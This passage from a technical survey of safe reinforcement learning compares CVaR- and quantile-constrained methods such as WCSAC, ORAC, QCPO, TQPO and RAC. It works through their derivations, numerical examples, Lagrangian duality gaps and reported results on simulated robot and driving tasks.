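Changing how the critic's CVaR is computed made a larger difference than optimism. For these tasks, in both WCSAC and ORAC, McCarthy and colleagues replaced the average of the upper quantiles with a version of the minimum formula that also learns the VaR variable ν. With five runs each, this change alone lowered WCSAC's CVaR at ε = 0.5 from 14.3 to 9.0 on PointGoal1 and from 25.8 to 13.0 on PointButton1.

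The last test was CityLearn, a simulated building that must stay comfortable through random power cuts while drawing little electricity from the grid. The cost was the deviation from the desired temperature over a month, with a limit of 720 and ε = 0.05. Both tail methods met the limit, with a CVaR of 703 for ORAC and 700 for WCSAC, while SAC-Lagrangian reached 861. ORAC's reward of −1,299 was better than WCSAC's −1,418, but both were far below SAC-Lagrangian's −606.

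ORAC does not guarantee safety during training, and its exploration can be unsafe. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tested ORAC's exploration rule in three driving scenarios, with one training run each. ORAC had between 3,215 and 3,837 collisions and off-road events per scenario while collecting data. Their method, COX-Q, used the same critics but removed the part of the exploratory shift that would raise the predicted cost. It had between 1,123 and 1,794 such events, and the two methods had similar numbers of collisions in later tests. ORAC's final policy was also so hesitant when overtaking that it ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 test episodes.

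In navigation tasks with rare costs, changing the exploration rule made little difference. There, Li and colleagues identified underestimated costs as the main bottleneck.

### Randomness and ignorance

Uncertainty about the learned cost distribution (ignorance, for short) is separate from the randomness that the distribution describes. More data reduces ignorance but not the randomness.

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, measure randomness and ignorance separately for a simulated car at intersections with a blocked view. They train several quantile critics on different samples of the data. The spread of the averaged quantile function measures randomness, and the variance between the critics' means measures ignorance. If either is too high, a predefined backup policy takes over. The ignorance measure identified situations that the agent had not been trained on.

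For an action with 90/10 costs that the agent has tried many times, all critics should predict nearly the same distribution, running from 0 to 100. The randomness is large and the disagreement is close to zero. For an action the agent has never tried, one critic might predict a cost of 20 with certainty and another a cost of 60 with certainty. The disagreement is then large, even though neither distribution has any spread.

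Comparing only the critics' means can miss epistemic uncertainty about the tail. If one critic predicts a certain cost of 10 and another predicts a cost of 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, both means are 10, but the CVaRs at ε = 0.1 are 10 and 100. ORAC avoids this by comparing the critics quantile by quantile. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) does the same and uses the disagreement to choose training data.

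Whether disagreement among critics should make an agent bolder or more careful depends on what the agent is doing. ORAC lowers its cost estimates where critics disagree, to collect informative data. Wu and colleagues raise theirs, both for training the policy and for adjusting the multiplier. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four critics' estimates, so that a single low one cannot make an action look safe. Optimistic exploration is acceptable in a simulator, where a collision harms nobody, but on a physical robot each mistaken guess may cause damage.

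Disagreement between critics is also an imperfect measure of ignorance. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that it can come from unstable training as well as missing data, and that it does not prove an action unsafe. Li and colleagues warn that critics trained on shared targets may also make overly similar predictions for unfamiliar actions. Hoel and colleagues counter this by adding a different fixed random network to each critic, which keeps the predictions apart where there is no data to make them agree.

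None of these methods can detect a catastrophe that is absent from the data and happens in a familiar situation. Suppose a robot has one chance in 10,000 per episode of a part failure that costs 1,000,000. If all other episodes cost nothing, this failure adds 0.0001 · 1,000,000/0.1 = 1,000 to the CVaR at ε = 0.1. But there is a 64% chance that it never happens in 4,500 training episodes, in which case the learned distribution will not include it. If the part fails during routine movements that the robot has made thousands of times, the critics in the ensemble will all predict low costs for them. SL-SAC's record of recent costs will not contain the failure either. Someone who knows that the part can fail has to add that knowledge, for instance by simulating the failure during training.

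## Constraining one quantile instead of the tail average: QCPO and TQPO

The methods so far limit the average cost of the worst episodes, but some designers care more about how often the cost exceeds a limit. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that can reach its goal by two paths. Path 1 has the lower mean cost, but its cost distribution has a longer right tail, so its cost exceeds 10 more often than path 2's does. If a cost above 10 is a catastrophe, the designer wants path 2, but a limit on the mean favours path 1.

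### When to limit a probability

The two-path example supports limiting the tail, but a CVaR limit might also select path 2. Jung and colleagues choose between the two constraints by what the designer needs to know. An insurer setting a premium needs the average size of large losses, which is the CVaR. A company building self-driving cars needs to guarantee a limit on the probability of an accident, P(C > d) ≤ ε, which is a limit on the quantile F⁻¹(1 − ε).

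A CVaR limit also guarantees this probability, but it can sacrifice reward. If episode costs follow an exponential distribution and ε = 0.1, the VaR is 2.3 times the mean cost and the CVaR is 3.3 times the mean. A policy whose CVaR equals d then has a cost above d in only 3.7% of episodes, although the designer would have accepted 10%.

The main objection to a quantile limit is that it ignores how far the cost exceeds it. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in contact with a hazard, and d = 15. The sixteenth contact makes the episode a violation, and further contacts don't change the probability of violation. An agent that tracks its costs can then drive through hazards for the rest of the episode, as long as this happens in at most a fraction ε of episodes. Under a CVaR limit, every further contact adds to the penalty. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Extreme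 Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that quantile methods neglect rare extreme samples. They fit a separate distribution to the costs above a threshold, but did not compare their method with the quantile methods below.

An ordinary limit on the mean cost is enough for some accident limits, without a quantile or CVaR. If the first collision in an episode has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the undiscounted mean cost of an episode is the probability of a collision. A quantile becomes useful when failure depends on an accumulated total, such as time spent in a danger zone. One can still turn that total into a single yes-or-no cost at the end of the episode, as Chow and colleagues did. But such costs are sparse, and Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, find that methods based on them become unstable as the permitted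 probability of failure shrinks. A later section covers their alternative, a bound based on the mean and variance.

### Why a quantile has no ordinary policy gradient

The policy gradient theorem applies to an expected sum of per-step costs. Quantiles, like other tail statistics, do not add up across steps. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with an independent 8% chance of a cost of 10. The 0.9-quantile of each step's cost is 0, so these sum to 0. But the chance of at least one cost is 1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%, so the 0.9-quantile of the total is 10.

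One episode gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a mean. Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023) point out in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms* that no unbiased estimate is available for the gradient of a quantile, because that gradient depends on the quantile's true value, which changes with the policy.

Jung and colleagues' Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO) approximates the quantile by an expected sum so that the theorem applies. Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO) estimates the quantile gradient from sampled costs.

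### QCPO: relating the quantiles of successive states

For the remaining discounted cost from state s, let F(z; s) be the distribution function, f(z; s) the density and q(s) the quantile at 1 − ε. After a step with cost c, the total from s stays within q(s) if the cost from the next state s′ is at most

x = (q(s) − c)/γ

This is the remaining allowance of the earlier section, for an agent that started at s with an allowance of q(s). By the definition of q(s), the total stays within it with probability 1 − ε, so

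E[F(x; s′)] = 1 − ε

The next state has its own quantile q(s′), at which F(q(s′); s′) is also 1 − ε. QCPO treats the distribution function as a straight line between x and q(s′):

1 − ε ≈ F(x; s′) + f(x; s′) · (q(s′) − x)

Taking the mean of both sides cancels 1 − ε and leaves E[f(x; s′) · (q(s′) − x)] ≈ 0. Rescaling gives a weighted temporal-difference relation, which links the quantiles of successive states:

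E[ μ · (c + γq(s′) − q(s)) ] ≈ 0,  with μ = f(x; s′)/(γ f(q(s); s))

The weights μ have a mean of 1, so q(s) is approximately the weighted mean of c + γq(s′). The weight is large for steps after which the total cost is likely to be close to q(s). For a mean cost, the relation is exact and every weight is 1.

Suppose the current step has zero cost and γ = 1. The policy chooses between a safe and a risky action with equal probability. The remaining cost is exponentially distributed, with mean 5 after the safe action and mean 10 after the risky one. At ε = 0.1, the quantiles after the two actions are 11.5 and 23.0, and the true quantile before the choice is 17.7. The weights are 0.51 for the safe action and 1.49 for the risky one, which gives an estimate of 20.1.

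The estimate is too high because the density usually falls in the right tail, which makes the distribution function flatten and lie below its tangent line. Wherever this holds, the weighted mean can only overstate the quantile.

### QCPO: an added cost at every step

The next step is to write the weighted mean as an ordinary one. Define an added cost

c̃(s, a) = (μ − 1) · (c + γq(s′))

Then q(s) ≈ E[c + c̃ + γq(s′)], without weights. Applying this relation from the start state onwards turns the quantile into an expected sum:

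q(s₀) ≈ E[ Σₜ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + c̃(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

The added cost still depends on the policy through the densities and quantiles, so QCPO computes this cost for the policy that collected the latest data and holds it fixed during the update. QCPO builds on PPO, which keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

Jung and colleagues prove an error bound under these assumptions:

- The distribution function of the remaining cost is strictly increasing and smooth.
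- Each state and action lead to one certain next state.
- A constant M bounds how far the quantile can shift in one step.
- Within M of the quantile, the average slope of the distribution function lies between 1/(1 + χ) and 1/(1 − χ) times the density at the quantile, with χ below ½.
- When the policy changes, the added cost changes by at most K times the largest KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities in any state. (KL divergence is a measure of how much two distributions differ.)

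If D is that largest divergence, the error in the expected sum is at most

χM/((1 − χ)(1 − γ)) + KD/(1 − γ)

The first term comes from the straight-line approximation and the second from holding the added cost fixed. Both grow with the effective length of the episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and M = 1, the first term is 11, while the cost limit in the experiments is 15. Another theorem shows that an update improves the true Lagrangian if its predicted gain exceeds a penalty for changing the policy plus a similar approximation loss.

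Some of these assumptions don't hold in the experiments. Three of the four test tasks generate new goals at random, so the next state is uncertain. The smoothness assumption also fails, as it does in Chow and colleagues' proof, because an episode's total can take only finitely many values.

The last assumption is much stronger than the continuity condition that Jung and colleagues describe. With a single constant K, it implies that the added cost does not depend on the policy at all. KL divergence shrinks with the square of a small change in policy, so one can move from one policy to another in n small steps, each with a divergence of order 1/n². The total change in the added cost is then at most of order 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows.

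It clearly does in the example with the two exponential actions. The table compares each action's exact effect on the quantile with two versions of the QCPO advantage. Only the difference between the actions affects the policy gradient.

| Quantity | Safe action | Risky action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect on the quantile | −6.2 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Advantage in the theorem, μ(c + γq(s′)) − q(s) | −11.8 | 16.7 | 28.5 |
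| Advantage in the algorithm, μ(c + γq(s′) − q(s)) | −3.1 | 8.0 | 11.1 |

The theorem's version gives more than twice the true difference, and making the two actions more alike does not fix this. Jung and colleagues implement the other version because both have the same mean over the policy's actions. But the two differ for individual actions, so they give different gradients. The implemented version is only 10% off here, but the improvement theorem does not cover it.

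At later steps, QCPO still uses the quantile of the remaining cost from the current state. Like WCSAC, it therefore gives an action the same penalty whether the episode has accumulated no cost or has nearly reached its limit.

### QCPO: the tail model and the multiplier

The weights require densities, and a quantile critic does not supply them directly. QCPO's critic outputs 25 quantiles, at the fractions 0.02, 0.06 and so on up to 0.98. Two further network outputs, α and β, fit a Weibull distribution to the top eight:

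P(Z > z) = exp(−(z/β)^α)

The tail is exponential when α = 1, falls about as fast as a Gaussian tail when α = 2, and is heavier than exponential when α is below 1. QCPO learns the rate of decay for each state, whereas the Gaussian critic in the first version of WCSAC fixes it in advance.

The density ratio μ varied too much in practice, so the implementation replaces it with 1 + log μ, clipped to between 0.5 and 1.5. The paper's appendix evaluates both densities at the next state, although the derivation requires the current state in the denominator. If the code does the same, the weight is close to 1 on every cost-free step, and QCPO relies mostly on plain differences between successive quantiles.

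The multiplier λ does not depend on any of these approximations. QCPO collects the total costs of 100 episodes, takes their quantile at 1 − ε and raises λ if that quantile exceeds d. This avoids the feedback problem in WCSAC, but the estimate is noisy. The standard deviation of a quantile estimated from N episodes is about √(ε(1 − ε)/N)/f(q), a formula that Gao and colleagues use in their criticism of quantile methods. For exponential costs and N = 100, the standard deviation is 13% of the quantile at ε = 0.1 and 18% at ε = 0.02.

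### TQPO: a gradient from sampled costs

Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that QCPO has to model the cost distribution and that its quantile approximation is biased. They suggest this bias makes QCPO's policies too cautious and lowers their reward. Their method, TQPO, uses the formula from the earlier section, ∇q = −∇F(q)/f(q), where q is now the quantile of the whole episode's cost.

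The earlier section also gave the numerator as a mean over episodes with scores g:

−∇F(q) = E[ 1{C > q} g ]

TQPO leaves out the density in the denominator. Jiang and colleagues had done the same when maximising a quantile of reward, because dividing by a positive number does not change the direction of the gradient. In a Lagrangian, it does change the weight of the cost gradient relative to the reward gradient, but the multiplier can compensate. The policy then moves in the direction

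E[ (R − λ · 1{C > q}) g ]

so every episode that costs more than the current quantile receives the same penalty λ. For the quantile itself, TQPO keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way towards the quantile of each new batch.

In the example above, the risky action exceeds 17.7 in 17.1% of episodes and the safe one in 2.9%. The difference of 0.142, divided by the density of 0.0115, is 12.4, the exact value in the table. The sampled gradient can therefore be computed without a straight-line approximation or a Weibull tail. However, it is noisy, because only about a fraction ε of the episodes receive the penalty.

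*Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already observed that the problem would reduce to an ordinary decision process if the optimal quantile were known. Once q has settled at d, TQPO's penalty is essentially the one Chow and colleagues use for a probability limit. The penalties differ before then. If every episode costs more than d, a fixed threshold at d penalises them all equally, so the policy gets no signal about how to improve. TQPO's threshold moves with the costs, so it still separates the worst episodes from the others.

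A moving threshold can also fail. In the earlier risky-action example at p = 0.8, no episode's cost exceeds the 0.9-quantile, so the penalty vanishes, as it does for CVaR.

TQPO's published formulas have a sign error that makes them penalise episodes at or below the quantile, which would push costs up. Jiang and colleagues give the correct sign, and TQPO's code presumably uses it too, since its trained policies end close to their limits. The TQPO paper defines the quantile over the remaining costs from all states in a batch, which understates the quantile of whole-episode costs. If every episode had a total cost of 20, spread evenly over its steps, the pooled 0.9-quantile would be 18 instead of 20.

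### TQPO: tilting the multiplier's step size

The word "tilted" refers to the update of λ. Early in training, the quantile is often several times the limit, so λ rises fast. Once the policy is safe, the quantile lies between 0 and d, so λ can fall by at most ηd per update. With d = 15 and an initial quantile of 75, each early update raises λ by 60η, while later ones can lower it by at most 15η. As a result, λ overshoots and comes down slowly, and the policy is too cautious in the meantime.

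TQPO corrects for this lopsided spread of the quantile estimates around d. Let P_d be the share of estimates that lie at or below d, which the algorithm estimates afresh in each round of training, and let δ be a small constant. The step size is

η = (P_d + δ)/(1 + δ) if q ≥ d,  (1 − P_d + δ)/(1 + δ) if q < d

At first all the estimates exceed d, so P_d = 0. With δ = 0.1, λ rises with a step size of 0.09 and drops with a step size close to 1 as soon as an estimate falls below d. The ratio of the larger step size to the smaller is 11 to 1, although Li and colleagues put it at about 9. In the example with a quantile of 75, the early increases shrink from 60 to 5.5, and the largest possible decrease is 15. The two step sizes are equal when half the estimates lie on each side of d.

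The multiplier therefore responds most weakly when the policy is most dangerous. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a robot learning in the real world would violate the constraint more often before the penalty took effect.

### TQPO: what the convergence proof covers

Li and colleagues prove that q, θ and λ converge almost surely to the optimal solution. They keep Chow and colleagues' step-size conditions and the assumption that some policy stays strictly within the limit. They also assume that the Lagrangian has a smooth gradient and is strictly concave in θ. Strict concavity gives each λ a single best policy, which is why they can prove convergence to a global optimum, while Chow and colleagues proved convergence to a local one. With neural network policies, the Lagrangian is generally not strictly concave in θ.

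The proof also covers a simpler algorithm than the one in the experiments. The simpler algorithm replaces the PPO loss with the Lagrangian, whose gradient includes the density that TQPO leaves out. The published tilted step sizes never fall below δ/(1 + δ), so they do not shrink as the proof requires.

### Violation rates and rewards

Both papers use simulated robots in tasks based on Safety Gym. In SimpleButtonEnv, the robot alternates between two fixed buttons. DynamicEnv places each new goal at random, and GremlinEnv adds moving obstacles. As in the WCSAC experiments, each unsafe step has a cost of 1. With d = 15, a violation is an episode with more than 15 unsafe steps. These steps need not correspond to any particular number of accidents.

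Jung and colleagues trained each method ten times for 5 million steps, with target violation rates of ε = 0.1 and 0.2. They added a fourth task, DynamicButtonEnv, which has five wrong buttons. PPO-Lagrangian kept the mean cost near 15 but violated the limit in 30% to 35% of episodes. WCSAC with the Gaussian critic met the targets only in SimpleButtonEnv. QCPO ended close to its target in all four tasks, and in SimpleButtonEnv it earned more reward than WCSAC at the same target. In two tasks it also reached targets of 0.05 and 0.02, after a longer unsafe period at the start. The violation rates come from the latest 100 training episodes of each run. If the true rate is 10%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about three percentage points in a single run.

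A further experiment suggests that much of the improvement came from the tail model. When Jung and colleagues replaced the Gaussian in WCSAC with a Weibull tail, the algorithm also met both targets in DynamicEnv while still constraining the CVaR. Neither paper reports the average cost of the violating episodes, so it is unclear whether the quantile limit made the remaining violations worse.

Li and colleagues compared TQPO with QCPO on the first three tasks, with five training runs per method.

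| Task | Target violation rate | QCPO violation rate | QCPO reward | TQPO violation rate | TQPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleButtonEnv | 10% | 8% | 8.6 | 11% | 16.1 |
| SimpleButtonEnv | 5% | 3% | 2.1 | 5% | 14.2 |
| DynamicEnv | 10% | 9% | 10.0 | 10% | 14.4 |
| DynamicEnv | 5% | 3% | 3.5 | 6% | 12.5 |
| GremlinEnv | 10% | 8% | 0.33 | 10% | 0.77 |
| GremlinEnv | 5% | 6% | −1.43 | 7% | −0.66 |

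TQPO earned more reward than QCPO in every row. Li and colleagues state that TQPO satisfies all the constraints, but its violation rate is above the target in three of the six rows, by one or two points. QCPO's rate is above the target in one row. For most rates the reported spread between runs is one point, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

QCPO's lower violation rates don't fully explain its lower reward, because its policies also earned less than TQPO's at a given level of safety. In SimpleButtonEnv, TQPO with the 5% target had fewer violations than QCPO with the 10% target, yet it earned a reward of 14.2 while QCPO earned 8.6. The pattern was the same in DynamicEnv, where TQPO earned 12.5 and QCPO earned 10.0.

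Li and colleagues also added the two parts of TQPO one at a time at the 5% target. In SimpleButtonEnv, replacing QCPO's gradient with the sampled one raised the reward from 2.1 to 10.3, and adding the tilt raised it to 14.2. In DynamicEnv, the sampled gradient raised the reward only from 3.5 to 5.3, and the tilt then raised it to 12.5. With fixed step sizes of 0.2 upwards and 0.8 downwards, the rewards were nearly as high (13.9 and 11.9), but the violation rate rose to 8% in both tasks.

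The same tests cast doubt on the claim that a biased quantile approximation made QCPO over-cautious. When QCPO used the tilted multiplier but kept its own gradient, its violation rate rose from 3% to exactly 5% in both tasks. QCPO's original multiplier already used measured costs, so a biased approximation could distort the direction of the policy updates but not the level at which λ stopped rising. The excess caution more likely arose because λ had overshot and was still falling when training ended.

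## Whether the Lagrangian finds the best safe policy

The algorithms described so far adjust λ until the cost statistic meets its limit. A run that settles this way produces a safe policy, but another safe policy may earn much more reward. Even with exact estimates, the algorithms can miss the best safe policy for two reasons. The policy's input may not include the cost already incurred in the episode, and there may be no λ at which the best safe policy maximises the Lagrangian.

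### Why the cost so far matters

Suppose an episode begins with an unavoidable cost of 0 or 20, each with probability ½. The agent can then accept a further cost of 10 for a reward of 1. The CVaR limit is 25 at ε = 0.1. If the policy doesn't depend on the first cost, the agent can accept at most 10% of the time. At that rate, 5% of episodes cost 30, the rest of the worst tenth cost 20, and the mean reward is 0.1. If the policy does depend on the first cost, the agent can accept every time after a cost of 0 and 10% of the time after a cost of 20. The costs in the worst tenth are unchanged, but the mean reward is 0.55.

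Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, worked out how much of the history a policy must use to minimise the CVaR of cost. They fix the VaR variable ν, find the policy with the smallest expected excess E[(C − ν)⁺], and then search over ν. For a fixed ν, the expected excess is an ordinary expected cost once the state includes the remaining allowance, which is what is left of ν after the costs so far. The best policy therefore needs only the current state, the allowance and, in episodes of fixed length, the step number.

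The search over ν is harder because each candidate value requires solving a full decision problem, and the resulting curve is generally not convex, even though the CVaR formula is convex in ν for any single policy. Bäuerle and Ott did this search for the problem of a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, each won with probability 0.8. At ε = 0.877 the best strategy is to bet everything in every round, which ends with either 160 units or nothing, while at ε = 0.025 it is to never bet.

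Chow and colleagues extend this result to CVaR-constrained problems and state that a deterministic policy with this memory is optimal. They are right about the memory, since for a fixed ν the constraint is again a limit on an expected excess, but the optimal policy need not be deterministic. In the example above, the best policy has to randomise after a cost of 20.

WCSAC, QCPO and TQPO all train policies that depend only on the current state. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), most policy-gradient methods for CVaR have this restriction. The same paper identifies the sparse learning signal as a drawback of Bäuerle and Ott's approach, because the penalty arrives only at the end of the episode.

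### Choosing the best CVaR at each step

A common way to make an agent with a distributional critic risk-averse is to choose, in every state, the action whose future return has the best CVaR. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, Lim and Malik (2022) proved that this rule can fail to find the best policy even when that policy needs no memory.

This version of their counterexample uses costs and illustrative numbers. With probability 0.8, the episode ends at once without cost. Otherwise the agent reaches a fork, where it chooses between a sure cost of 90 and a gamble that costs 100 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The tail fraction is 0.1.

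| Choice at the fork | CVaR of remaining cost at the fork | CVaR of the whole episode's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Certain cost of 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Gamble | 100 | 40 |

The per-step rule selects the certain cost, which more than doubles the episode's CVaR. The error comes from using the same tail fraction everywhere. Only a fifth of episodes reach the fork, so the worst tenth of all episodes is the worst half of those that reach it. At a tail fraction of 0.5, the gamble's CVaR at the fork is 0.2 · 100/0.5 = 40, which is the correct figure. WCSAC's actor has the same fault, because its penalty is the CVaR of the remaining cost at a fixed ε.

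The per-step rule does not reliably optimise dynamic CVaR either. Dynamic CVaR is a different objective that applies CVaR at every step to the current cost plus the CVaR of the next state. Suppose the agent must first choose between a certain cost of 90 and a path that leads to the gamble with probability 0.2 and otherwise costs nothing. Under dynamic CVaR, which takes the worst tenth of the worst tenth, the path has a value of 100, so the agent should choose the certain cost. Under the per-step rule, the agent takes the path because the CVaR of its full cost distribution is only 40.

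Lim and Malik's remedy is for the agent to track the remaining allowance and use the learned distribution to choose the action with the smallest expected excess over it. At the fork with an allowance of 0, the gamble has an expected excess of 20 and the certain cost has an excess of 90, so the agent gambles. The critic still stores one distribution per state and action, regardless of the allowance. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that the method addresses the special case in which some optimal policy needs no memory.

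Lim and Malik leave open whether training converges to that policy, and in the fork it might not. If the agent currently accepts the certain cost, its VaR and allowance are both 90. The gamble then has an expected excess of 0.2 · 10 = 2 and the certain cost has none, so the rule keeps the worse choice. The exact CVaR gradient has the same problem, because the CVaR rises from 90 to 92.5 before falling to 40 as the probability of gambling goes from 0 to 1. A search over all values of ν, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, would find the better policy at ν = 0, but small steps from ν = 90 would not.

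In experiments the remedy usually helped. Lim and Malik built a three-step task with a choice at each step between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. In the last step, the per-step rule selects the less variable reward at every tail fraction below about 0.83, while the best memoryless policy selects it only below about 0.62, because high and low rewards partly cancel over three steps. The new rule achieved a better CVaR at every tail fraction tested. It also did better in option trading on ten stocks. On the Atari game Asterix, over three training runs, the per-step rule had a worse CVaR than an agent that ignored risk.

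*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also found that the per-step rule produced a noisy policy with a worse CVaR than an ordinary CVaR policy gradient. A corrected distributional method only matched the policy gradient.

### Feeding the quantile level to the policy

*Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a different form of memory. Its algorithm, Risk-Aware Constrained RL (RAC), gives the policy a quantile level u, which ranks the cost accumulated so far against the costs usually accumulated by the time the same state is reached. For example, u is 0.9 if nine in ten arrivals at the state have accumulated no more cost than the current one.

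A small ten-step task shows how much the memory helps. Without a limit, the best policy has a mean reward and a mean cost of 25. Yang, Jin and colleagues set a limit of 15 and approximated the best policies by enumeration.

| Tail fraction ε | Best reward without memory | Best reward with the quantile level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 0.5 | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| 0.1 | 9.40 | 13.93 |

Memory makes no difference under a limit on the mean, but it raises the reward by 48% when the limit applies to the worst tenth of outcomes.

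RAC obtains the quantile level from a second distributional critic, which predicts the cost accumulated up to a given state and action. This critic's training target is the current step's cost plus its prediction for the previous state and action. The critic outputs a cost for each quantile level, so RAC inverts this function to find the level that matches the recorded cost.

To make the inversion easy, the critic for the larger tasks computes the cost as A + B cos(πu), where A and B depend on the state and action. Every distribution of this form is symmetric and has most of its probability near the two ends, so the critic cannot represent a long right tail. The policy may therefore receive inaccurate levels in episodes with unusually high costs.

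RAC also needs a penalty for each state, and derives it from a bound on the total cost:

quantile of the total at v ≤ quantile of the past cost at u + quantile of the future cost at 1 − u + v,  for v ≤ u

For example, let u = 0.95 and v = 0.92. The past cost exceeds its 0.95-quantile with probability 0.05, and the future cost exceeds its 0.97-quantile with probability 0.03. The total can exceed the sum of the two quantiles only if at least one cost exceeds its own quantile, which happens with probability at most 0.08. RAC penalises the policy when the sum of the two quantiles exceeds a limit.

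This penalty does not solve Lim and Malik's counterexample. Every episode that reaches the fork has a past cost of 0. At the upper quantiles that RAC uses, the future cost is 100 for the gamble and 90 for the certain option, so the certain option has the lower penalty. RAC's policy has memory, but its penalty does not account for how rarely the agent reaches a state.

The published limit on the sum also seems too strict. It is d divided by the weight that the risk measure gives the quantile, so for CVaR the limit is εd. With d = 25 and ε = 0.1, each upper quantile would have to stay below 2.5, although keeping them all below 25 would be enough.

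Yang, Jin and colleagues compared RAC with WCSAC on two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25, using 100 test episodes.

| Task | ε | WCSAC reward | WCSAC CVaR | RAC reward | RAC CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 15.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 32.0 | −3.1 | 16.3 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 25.0 | −3.7 | 20.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.9 | 14.0 | 27.6 | −5.2 | 8.7 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 42.8 | −22.5 | 12.3 |
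| CarGoal1 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 46.2 | −28.8 | 13.0 |

RAC met the limit every time, and Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that it outperforms WCSAC. But in five of the six rows, RAC earned less reward than a robot that never moved would have. The reward in these tasks measures progress towards the goals, so a motionless robot would earn about 0 at almost no cost. Memory should have allowed more reward within the limit, but the table shows the opposite. RAC and WCSAC also differ in base algorithm and penalty, and the comparison does not include RAC without the quantile level.

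The results were better when the limit applied to the worst possible cost. In a simulated drone task, neither RAC nor PPO-Lagrangian violated the limit, and RAC earned slightly more reward (−28.3 against −29.9). In a task of assigning jobs to servers, RAC exceeded the budget in 12% of cases and PPO-Lagrangian in 46%, though RAC's reward was lower. Sauté, an earlier method that adds the remaining budget to the state, exceeded the budget in at least 83% of cases at each of three settings.

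### When no multiplier selects the best safe policy

Memory gives an algorithm more policies to choose from, but the algorithm must still find the best safe one by maximising the Lagrangian.

For a given λ, let D(λ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. D(λ) is never below the reward of the best safe policy, because a policy within the limit incurs no penalty. The dual problem is to find the λ with the smallest D(λ). The duality gap is the difference between this smallest value and the best safe reward. If the gap is positive, the best safe policy does not maximise the Lagrangian at any λ.

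Problems that limit mean cost have no duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a mean cost strictly below the limit. The result is not obvious because, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, the problem is not convex in the policy. But one can mix two policies by choosing one at random at the start of each episode, and the mixture's mean reward and mean cost are then averages of the two policies' means.

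CVaR is concave in the cost distribution, so the CVaR of a mixture of two policies is at least the average of their CVaRs. It is often higher, because the mixture's worst episodes come mostly from the worse policy. A mixture of two safe policies can therefore be unsafe. At Lim and Malik's fork with a CVaR limit of 91, for example, the policy is safe if it gambles at most 25% of the time or at least 63.6% of the time, but not in between.

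The risky-action example shows the resulting gap. With limit d = 25 and probability p of the risky action, the mean reward is p and the CVaR is 200p up to p = 0.5, then 100. The best safe policy has p = 0.125 and earns 0.125. The Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(CVaR − 25)

For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is linear in p up to p = 0.5 and then rises with slope 1, so its maximum is at p = 0, where it equals 25λ, or at p = 1, where it equals 1 − 75λ. The dual value is the minimum of this maximum over λ. The minimum occurs where the two values are equal, at λ = 0.01, which gives a dual value of 0.25, twice the best safe reward.

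| p | Reward | CVaR | L at λ = 0.01 | L at λ = 0.005 with ν held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Using p = 1 in a quarter of episodes and p = 0 in the rest is equivalent to the policy with p = 0.25, whose CVaR is 50, above the limit. One would expect the figure of 0.25 if the mixture's CVaR were the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs, which is 25, just within the limit.

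An algorithm that fully optimises the policy for each λ would jump between p = 0 and p = 1 as λ crosses 0.01. Small gradient steps can do better. At λ = 0.005 the slope of L is zero for every p below 0.5, so p = 0.125 is a local saddle point, the kind of solution that Chow and colleagues' theorem describes.

### Holding ν fixed

The gap disappears when ν stays at 0, the VaR of the best safe policy. The constraint becomes a limit on an ordinary mean, E[C⁺]/0.1 ≤ 25, and the Lagrangian is

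L(p, λ) = p − λ(200p − 25)

This is a straight line over the whole range of p. Its maximum is the larger of 25λ and 1 − 175λ. That maximum is smallest at λ = 0.005, where it equals the best safe reward, 0.125.

The order of optimisation explains the difference. The earlier calculation paired each policy with its own best ν before λ was chosen. At p = 1 the best ν is 100, which lowers the penalty enough to make the policy competitive. Fixing ν in advance prevents this. A poor choice of ν lowers the achievable reward but does not make the policy unsafe. With ν = 10, for instance, the constraint is 10 + 180p ≤ 25, and the best permitted reward falls to 0.083.

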